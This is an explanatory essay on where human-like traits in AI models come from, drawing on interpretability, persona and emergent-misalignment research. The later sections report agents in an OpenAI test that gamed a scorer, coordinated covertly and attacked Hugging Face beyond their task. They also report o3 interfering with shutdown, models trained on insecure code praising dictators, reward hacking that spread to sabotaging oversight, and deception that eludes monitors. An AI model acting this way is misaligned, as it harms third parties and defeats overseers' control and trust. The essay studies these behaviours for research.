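In July 2026, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic reported a similarity in how information moves inside a network, rather than in what the network represents. Their paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, compares Claude models with global workspace theory, a theory of the human brain. In this theory, most of the brain's work happens in many specialised processes that run side by side and out of awareness. A little of the information enters a shared workspace, where many processes can use it. People can describe this information, hold it in mind and reason with it.

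The researchers looked for internal patterns that make a model more likely to say a particular word, either immediately or later. They estimated each pattern's effect by averaging over a thousand texts, so as to find what the model is generally ready to talk about. Then they tested whether these patterns also do the other jobs of a workspace:

- **Reporting.** They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and name it. The pattern for "soccer" was active just before it answered "Soccer". When they replaced this pattern with the one for "rugby", the model said "Rugby".
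- **Holding something in mind.** They told the model to concentrate on citrus fruits while it copied a sentence about a painting. The pattern for "orange" became active, though the model wrote nothing about fruit. When they told it to work out 3² − 2 instead, "nine" appeared and then "seven".
- **Selecting.** When the model had to continue a passage with an adjective, it did so without the pattern for "adjective". That pattern appeared only when they asked what part of speech the next word would be.

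The researchers also tested whether these patterns matter more than the rest of what the model represents. They split its representation of each concept into a part made of the patterns and a remainder. The first part accounted for only about 6% or 7% of the variation. Yet swapping that part for another concept's put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the remainder. When the researchers suppressed the patterns, the model still wrote fluently but had difficulty with more complex reasoning that it did not write out.

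These experiments change the suspected cause and observe the effect, so they are much stronger evidence than a correlation. They show that a small, reportable part of the model's activity, which nobody designed the model to have, also plays a large role in its unspoken reasoning.

Gurnee and colleagues' experiments do not show that the model is built like a brain. The researchers say it has no clearly separate processes competing to enter the workspace. Information circulates in loops in the brain, but in these experiments it passes through the model's layers only once. Information also seems to enter the brain's workspace suddenly, and the researchers don't know whether the model has anything comparable. They take no position on whether the model has experiences.

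The method also starts with patterns linked to words, so it could miss a workspace whose contents are hard to put into words, and it mostly finds concepts that fit into a single token. Anthropic studied its own models, although it invited outside comments. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped to develop the brain theory, exchanged questions with the team for several weeks and say in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026) that the report changed partly in response. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an openly available model, which is a useful check but far from a full replication.

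### Why two minds might be alike

If a language model and a brain both have a workspace, the reason they share it matters more than the similarity itself, because each possible reason leads to a different prediction about minds with no connection to humans. They might share it because the world requires it, because they face the same limits, or because the model learned from people.

Similarities that come from the world should appear in any mind that deals with the same part of it. AlphaZero learned about threats to the king without seeing a human game, because no strong player can ignore them. Cats resemble dogs more than buses in so many ways that almost any learner would benefit from grouping cats with dogs. Researchers could test this idea by training networks on recordings whose content nobody chose, such as sonar or images from automatic cameras in a forest. If these networks grouped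 things in the same way as networks trained on people's photographs, the similarity would probably come from the world rather than from people's choices about what to photograph. Creatures in a different environment might still group things differently, since even on Earth a bat and a bee have little reason to sort plants in the same way.

Limits make minds similar only where the minds share those limits. A workspace could be a good solution for any system that has to combine many processes but can't connect each one directly to every other. Linking every pair of 100 processes takes 4,950 connections, while linking each process to a shared workspace takes only 100. Splitting problems into smaller goals could likewise help any mind with too little time to consider everything. But machines lack some human limits. Centaur, for example, could repeat far longer lists of digits than people can.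 Tom Griffiths argues in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (2020) that much of human thinking reflects short lives, a fixed amount of brain and the slowness of talking. A machine can directly copy what another machine has learned, so it has less need for the ways people cope with those limits.

Training on human data can make a model resemble us in ways that neither the world nor any limit requires. When asked how it adds, Claude 3.5 Haiku generates the explanation that it carries the 1, because people explain addition that way, though it adds in another way. The workspace could also come from human data. People write down mainly the thoughts they can report, so a network that learns to predict their writing may benefit from organising its own processing around reportable thoughts.

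Researchers could help separate these explanations by looking for a workspace in a network that has never processed human text, such as one that learned several games by playing against itself. It has no words, so they would have to look for patterns that affect its later moves, then test whether its planning depends mostly on a small set of them. If it had such a set, human text could not be the cause. If only networks trained on text had one, the resemblance to the brain would probably come from the people who wrote the text.

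## When should AI systems be expected to think like people?

Whether to expect a particular human trait in an AI system depends on where the trait would come from. Most leading systems learn first from human text, which is a good reason to expect human-like behaviour. They are then trained with rewards for getting certain results, and this training reinforces whatever behaviour earns the reward, human-like or not. Because these systems run on computers, they can also be left working all night and have some traits that no person has, such as being copyable.

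### Playing a character

A model that has only learned to predict text has no settled personality. It must predict what each character in a novel would do next, or what both sides of a quarrel on a web forum would say. Murray Shanahan and colleagues argued in *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) that people should think of a chatbot as playing a role in much the same way.

One example is the game of twenty questions. A human player thinks of an object and then answers questions about it. A chatbot may say it has thought of an object, but if the user makes it reveal the object several times from the same point in the game, it can name a different one each time. All of them fit its earlier answers, so it apparently never settled on one. A user who saw only one ending could not notice this. A newer model that can write private notes before it replies could choose an object and stick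 to it.

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that predicting text teaches a model to simulate many characters, including real people, fictional people and robots from stories. Developers then train it towards one of them, the helpful assistant that users talk to. Marks and colleagues compare the model to an author and the assistant to a character in the author's story. They think it makes sense to ask what the assistant believes and wants, even if it is risky to ask the same about the model.

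AI systems sometimes behave in ways that their developers had no obvious reason to encourage. When someone asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 why humans crave sugar, it wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". Anthropic's *The persona selection model* describes how Claude once promised to bring staff their snacks in person, dressed in a blazer and tie. In one test, researchers wrote the start of Claude Opus 4's private reasoning, a phrase about hiding a secret goal. The model continued that the goal was to make paperclips, a stock example in writing about dangerous AI. Its later training is unlikely to have rewarded an interest in paperclips, so the idea probably came from the text it was trained on earlier.

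The paperclip example shows that a model's characters are not all human. Its training text includes chatbots, murderous computers and people's guesses about what an AI would do. The account also covers only what the assistant says and decides, not the procedures the network uses.

Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a system's behaviour the character explains. The possibilities range from a neutral simulator, where any goals belong to the character, to a model that has strange goals of its own and uses the character as a mask. In one experiment, they gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was tossing a coin to choose the model's next task. Heads meant an easy probability problem, and tails meant a task that would help someone cause serious harm. The model continued the user's message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Before its assistant training,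 the same model typically showed no preference across 50 versions of the test.

So the assistant's preferences can affect text that the assistant is not supposed to be writing. This counts against the idea that the trained model is still a neutral predictor. It does not show that the model has alien goals hidden behind the assistant character, because the preferences were the assistant's usual ones.

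### From insecure code to praise for dictators

If a model infers a character from its training examples, a narrow set of examples could change its behaviour on unrelated subjects. Jan Betley and colleagues found such an effect in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with a program and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. Afterwards, the model sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes when people asked it about other things.

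A model trained on examples of insecure code gave hostile or harmful answers 20% of the time on eight questions the researchers had selected, and 6% of the time on a wider set of 48, as Nadaf recounts in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026). The effect largely disappeared when the users in the training examples said they wanted the insecure code for a security course. Because the code was the same in both cases, it can't explain the change alone.

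A made-up example shows how the user's reason for a request could matter. Suppose that out of 1,000 programmers, 950 are careful, 40 are careless and 10 are malicious. When asked for ordinary code, the careful ones write something insecure 1% of the time, the careless ones 50% and the malicious ones 80%. On average, 9.5 careful programmers, 20 careless ones and 8 malicious ones would then give an insecure answer. Seeing one insecure answer therefore raises the chance that its author is malicious from 1% to 8/37.5, or about 21%.

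| Kind of author | Before any answer | After one insecure answer | After two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 95% | 25% | 0.6% |
| Careless | 4% | 53% | 61% |
| Malicious | 1% | 21% | 39% |

A malicious author would also give harmful advice about money or health, so a model that moved towards this character would change its answers on those subjects too. If the user asks for insecure code to use in a course, all three kinds of programmer would supply it about equally often, so the percentages would stay the same. Marks and colleagues compare this to how children learn to bully if adults praise them for bullying, but learn to act if adults praise them for playing a bully in a school play.

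Training is at best a loose version of this calculation. After thousands of insecure answers, the calculation would make it almost certain that the author was malicious, but Betley's model gave hostile answers only some of the time. A similar experiment that didn't involve bad behaviour suggests that inferring an author is still the right general idea. Researchers trained a model to use outdated names for birds, and it then gave the number of US states as 38, which was correct in the late nineteenth century.

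Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI and extended it to bad advice in eight other subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. After training on wrong advice about cars, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money quickly. The researchers then looked for internal patterns that had become more active after training. Strengthening one of these patterns made the original model give harmful answers, and weakening it made the altered models give fewer. The researchers called this pattern a "toxic persona", and Marks and colleagues note that it also becomes active on quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text.

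Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, searched a million web documents for the text most closely connected with such patterns and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Strengthening individual patterns in four openly available models produced harmful answers up to 62% of the time.

Nadaf tested whether the character was there before the harmful training. A model read the same answers twice, once after an instruction that described the speaker as reckless and once after one that described the speaker as cautious, so any difference in its internal activity had to come from the description of the speaker. Nadaf then trained the model on bad advice while blocking the patterns that made up this difference, and harmful answers fell from 27.7% to zero. But the blocking also stopped the model from learning to give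 the bad advice, so it may simply have prevented the training from working. Nadaf also failed to reproduce the contrast between insecure code and the same code for a course. Harmful answers were, if anything, more common after the course version.

Narrow training might instead just damage a model's earlier safety training, as the full title of *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) suggests, but Wang and colleagues have evidence against this as a complete explanation. They repeated their experiment on a version of GPT-4o that had never received safety training, and it became about as misaligned as the ordinary version. They also found that about 200 harmless examples were enough to reverse the effect of the insecure code, which is easier to understand if the model had changed roles than if it had lost an ability.

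### What training by reward adds

Developers also train language models by reinforcement learning. As AlphaZero shows, this can produce purposeful behaviour with nothing human to imitate.

By the time a language model is trained with rewards, it has already learned to represent many characters. Wang and colleagues rewarded a reasoning model for wrong answers and found that it became more harmful in general. Its written reasoning sometimes mentioned a "bad boy" persona. A reward carries far less information than a written example, so the researchers suggest the training drew on a character the model could already represent.

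Anthropic researchers found in 2025 that a model that learned to earn rewards by cheating also began to misbehave in other ways, according to *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026). The wider misbehaviour disappeared when they trained the model on documents that broke the link between this kind of cheating and being bad. Standard safety training made the model behave well in conversation but not on tasks it carried out by itself. Wang and colleagues found a milder effect in a model that cheated on real coding tasks. It became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, but not broadly malicious.

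Reward can also lead to behaviour that fits no character. Marks and colleagues imagine a model that can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers reward the model for being well informed but also for denying any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to play an Alice who lies, or it could switch to Bob whenever someone mentions those Olympics. Bob would be telling the truth, so the system would mislead people without any of its characters lying, and someone who checked only for signs that a character knew it was lying would miss the deception.

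In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom tried to predict what very capable machines would do without assuming anything about human nature. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. His orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal an agent pursues for its own sake. For example, a very intelligent machine's only final goal might be to calculate digits of pi. AlphaZero illustrates the point on a small scale, because the same training method would have taught it to lose skilfully if its designers had rewarded losing.

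Some philosophers think that a sufficiently intelligent being would recognise what is morally right and want to do it. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds instead that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any goal. He could accept that there are moral facts and still hold this thesis, since a machine might be excellent at planning without caring about them. The thesis is only about what is possible, so it doesn't settle which goals a particular kind of training will produce. Bostrom allowed that a machine made from a human template might inherit human motives, and a model that learned from human text partly fits this description.

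Nick Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis is that the same intermediate steps are useful for many different final goals. A machine that calculates pi and a machine that searches for medicines would both benefit from more computers, better methods and continued operation. Neither would need greed or a fear of death to pursue these. The prediction holds only when a system can take such steps and they would help its goal more than hinder it. A chess program does not try to obtain more computers, because it can only choose chess moves.

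Researchers have tested whether models try to avoid being turned off. In *Shutdown Resistance in Reasoning Models* (2025), Palisade Research gave OpenAI's o3 math problems and warned it partway through that the computer would shut down. The model often interfered with the shutdown, sometimes even when it had been told to allow it. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda repeated the test in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), and the resistance disappeared when they made clear that the shutdown took priority over the problems. A drive to survive should not have disappeared so easily, so the model was probably trying to finish its task.

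### Why did agents attack Hugging Face?

In July 2026, OpenAI tested the computer security skills of thousands of AI agents. Hundreds of them ended up attacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI let outside investigators read the agents' messages and written reasoning. The results are in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the research organisation METR with help from Redwood Research.

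The test's designers had unintentionally made some of the tasks impossible. The agents were supposed to work separately, but about 1,200 found a way to leave one another messages, and about 700 joined the attack. They had already worked out how to produce the correct answers without doing the tasks properly. OpenAI had not set up any check on how they reached those answers, but the agents believed an automatic scorer would check this, so they looked for ways to fool it.

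METR used an AI system to classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It labeled 97 as interested in the scorer, with this as the main motive for about 60, and about 30 as mainly seeking solutions or records of other agents' attempts. The investigators did not have time to check the classifications carefully, and an agent's written reasoning may not show why it acted.

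Bostrom's second thesis fits much of this behaviour. Information about the scorer would help any agent that wanted to pass, and access to other computers is useful for many purposes. About two thirds of the 100 agents showed a broader interest in getting shared equipment or passwords. Training by reward could explain why passing mattered so much to them, but METR's investigation did not cover how training produced the behaviour. A reader commenting on Cotra's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) similarly suggested that the agents were trying very hard to complete a task and found communication and concealment useful.

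A villainous character fits these agents less well. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that their main target was the scorer and that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. They also had some scruples. When one agent proposed emailing a real researcher to ask for access to data, another objected that this would be manipulative, and the first dropped the idea. Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task but joined anyway. One reasoned that the task was impossible and added, "peers doing it. We should continue."

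That excuse sounds very human, and so does some of the agents' other behaviour. They expressed excitement at finding one another, shared discoveries that did not help their own tasks, and apologised for false alarms. Some risked their own chances of passing so that the others could learn something. Cotra, one of the investigators, writes that they pressed each other into these sacrifices "in a very human way".

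The sacrifices are the hardest part to explain. An agent that cared only about its own score, or about continuing to run, should have refused. Some agents had little to lose because they already expected to fail, but others had plenty of time left. They may have learned loyalty from human text, or their training may have rewarded teamwork. Bostrom's theses are also consistent with the sacrifices if an agent's goal included the success of the others, but then the explanation depends mostly on that goal rather than on the theses.

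The most likely explanation is that the agents' aim came mostly from reward and the way they pursued it came mostly from text. Researchers could test this in a secure copy of the environment. If the agents stopped caring about the scorer once they knew nobody would score them, that would support the reward explanation. If they made sacrifices for agents they believed to be similar to themselves, but not for a simple program that needed the same help, that would suggest something like fellow feeling. Researchers could also compare the model before and after training on such tasks.

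### Copies, stamina and uneven abilities

Human text contains few examples of what it is like to be one of many copies. Marks and colleagues mention coordination with copies and comfort with being turned off as traits that seldom appear in fiction. A model may therefore react as a person would, even when that reaction does not suit its situation. Death ends everything a person could do, but when one run of a model ends, other copies continue and developers can start more. If a model wanted to protect itself, it is unclear whether "itself" would mean one run or every copy.

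Copies of a model can work together in ways that people can't. METR saw agents immediately understand messages that seemed far too short to make sense, possibly because the agents were the same or similar models working on similar tasks. But copies are poor at checking one another, because whatever misleads one is likely to mislead the others. If ten people each make a certain mistake one time in ten, independently, all ten will make it only once in ten billion times. Ten copies of a model may all make it nearly one time in ten. A second opinion is therefore more useful when it comes from a different model or a person.

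A model doesn't get hungry or sleepy. If it reads each document in a new conversation, it can read the ten-thousandth as carefully as the first. But in one very long conversation, it may lose track of early instructions. This can look like tiredness, but the remedy is to start a new conversation with a good summary. A model may also say that it is tired, since people who have worked for hours often say so.

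A model's abilities can be uneven in ways a teacher would not expect. Marks and colleagues mention models with advanced mathematical skills that claimed 9.11 was larger than 9.9 or miscounted the letter "r" in "strawberry". The counting mistake is less odd than it seems, because a model receives tokens rather than separate letters. Models have also failed altered riddles. In a well-known riddle, a surgeon can't operate on a boy because the boy is the surgeon's son, and the solution is that the surgeon is his mother. Some models gave the same solution even when the riddle stated that the surgeon was the boy's father.

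People usually learn to compare decimals long before they can do advanced mathematics, so the harder skill is good evidence of the easier one. A model may learn them in a different order, so it might do advanced mathematics and still compare two decimals incorrectly. Newer models get many of the famous examples right, but they may still fail on an easy question that nobody has tried. Marks and colleagues compare such mistakes to a story in which a character says that water boils at 50°C. The author may believe the false figure too, rather than intending the character to be wrong.

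### Can a model explain itself?

Some of what models write about themselves is plainly false, so asking a model how it reached an answer is easy but not always reliable. Marks and colleagues describe a case in which o3 wrote that it had run code on its own laptop, though it has no laptop. People often say they have run code on their laptops, so the model could have learned to make this claim from text.

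Other reports do depend on what is happening inside the model. Jack Lindsey tested this in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). He recorded the internal pattern for an idea, such as text in capital letters, and added it to a model's activity during an unrelated conversation. He then asked whether the model noticed an inserted thought. At the best setting, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the idea about 20% of the time. It did not make such claims when he had inserted nothing, so it was not just guessing. In 2026 experiments by Gurnee and colleagues, replacing a model's internal pattern for "soccer" also changed which sport it said it had thought of.

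Models can also sometimes describe their own habits. In *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to prefer gambles to safe options, using examples that never described this as risk-taking. When they asked the model to describe its attitude to risk, it gave accurate answers such as "bold".

None of these experiments shows that a model's explanation of how it reached a particular answer is reliable. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues added hints to multiple-choice questions and examined cases in which a model switched to the hinted answer, and so had almost certainly used the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint in only 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1's in 39%.

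People are not very good at explaining their own choices either. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) describes a study in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings. The pair on the far right was the most popular, with 40% of the choices, and the pair on the far left got 12%. The shoppers said they had chosen the best quality, and none mentioned position.

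A model's explanation of its own reasoning is good evidence only if the model would have given a different one had it worked differently. Fluent explanations often fail this test because models have read so many human explanations. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, would presumably say that it carries the 1 when adding, whether or not it does. A better way to check an explanation is to change the model's input. Suppose a model rejects a loan application and says the applicant's income is too low. The bank can raise the income on the application and see whether the decision changes, then restore the income and change only the applicant's name. If changing the name changes the decision, the stated reason was at best incomplete.

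### Testing everyday expectations

Someone who assumes a model is like a person may trust it with an easy task because it did a hard one, or believe an explanation because it sounds sincere. They may also look for malice and miss a system that does harm only because it is trying to pass a test.

Assuming that a model is strange can be just as misleading. Someone who expected GPT-4o's behaviour to be unintelligible would not have thought to look for a toxic character inside it. Dismissing all of a model's emotional language as decoration could also mean missing a useful warning. According to Marks and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes expressed panic while playing Pokémon, and its reasoning seemed to get worse when it did. A user who saw such words would have had good reason to check its next moves, even if the model felt no panic and a difficult moment in the game caused both the words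 and the mistakes.

The table applies this to four things that people commonly expect of one another.

| Expectation | What supports it | What undercuts it | How to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| It can solve hard problems, so it can solve easy ones | Many hard problems include easier ones as steps | Models with advanced mathematical skills have said that 9.11 is larger than 9.9 | Test the easy task itself, with several changes of detail |
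| The reason it gives is the real one | Models can sometimes report their internal states and habits | Claude 3.7 Sonnet usually failed to mention hints it had used | Change the stated reason and see whether the answer changes, then change something it did not mention |
| An emotion it shows affects it as it would a person | Gemini's expressions of panic went with worse reasoning | The same difficulty could have caused both | Give it the same problem with and without the emotional passages, and compare the results |
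| It wants to survive | Staying in operation helps with many goals, and AI characters in stories often fight to stay on | Some agents in the Hugging Face incident gave up their own runs, and o3 stopped resisting shutdown when the instructions were clear | Give it a task that being shut down would not harm, and see whether it still resists |
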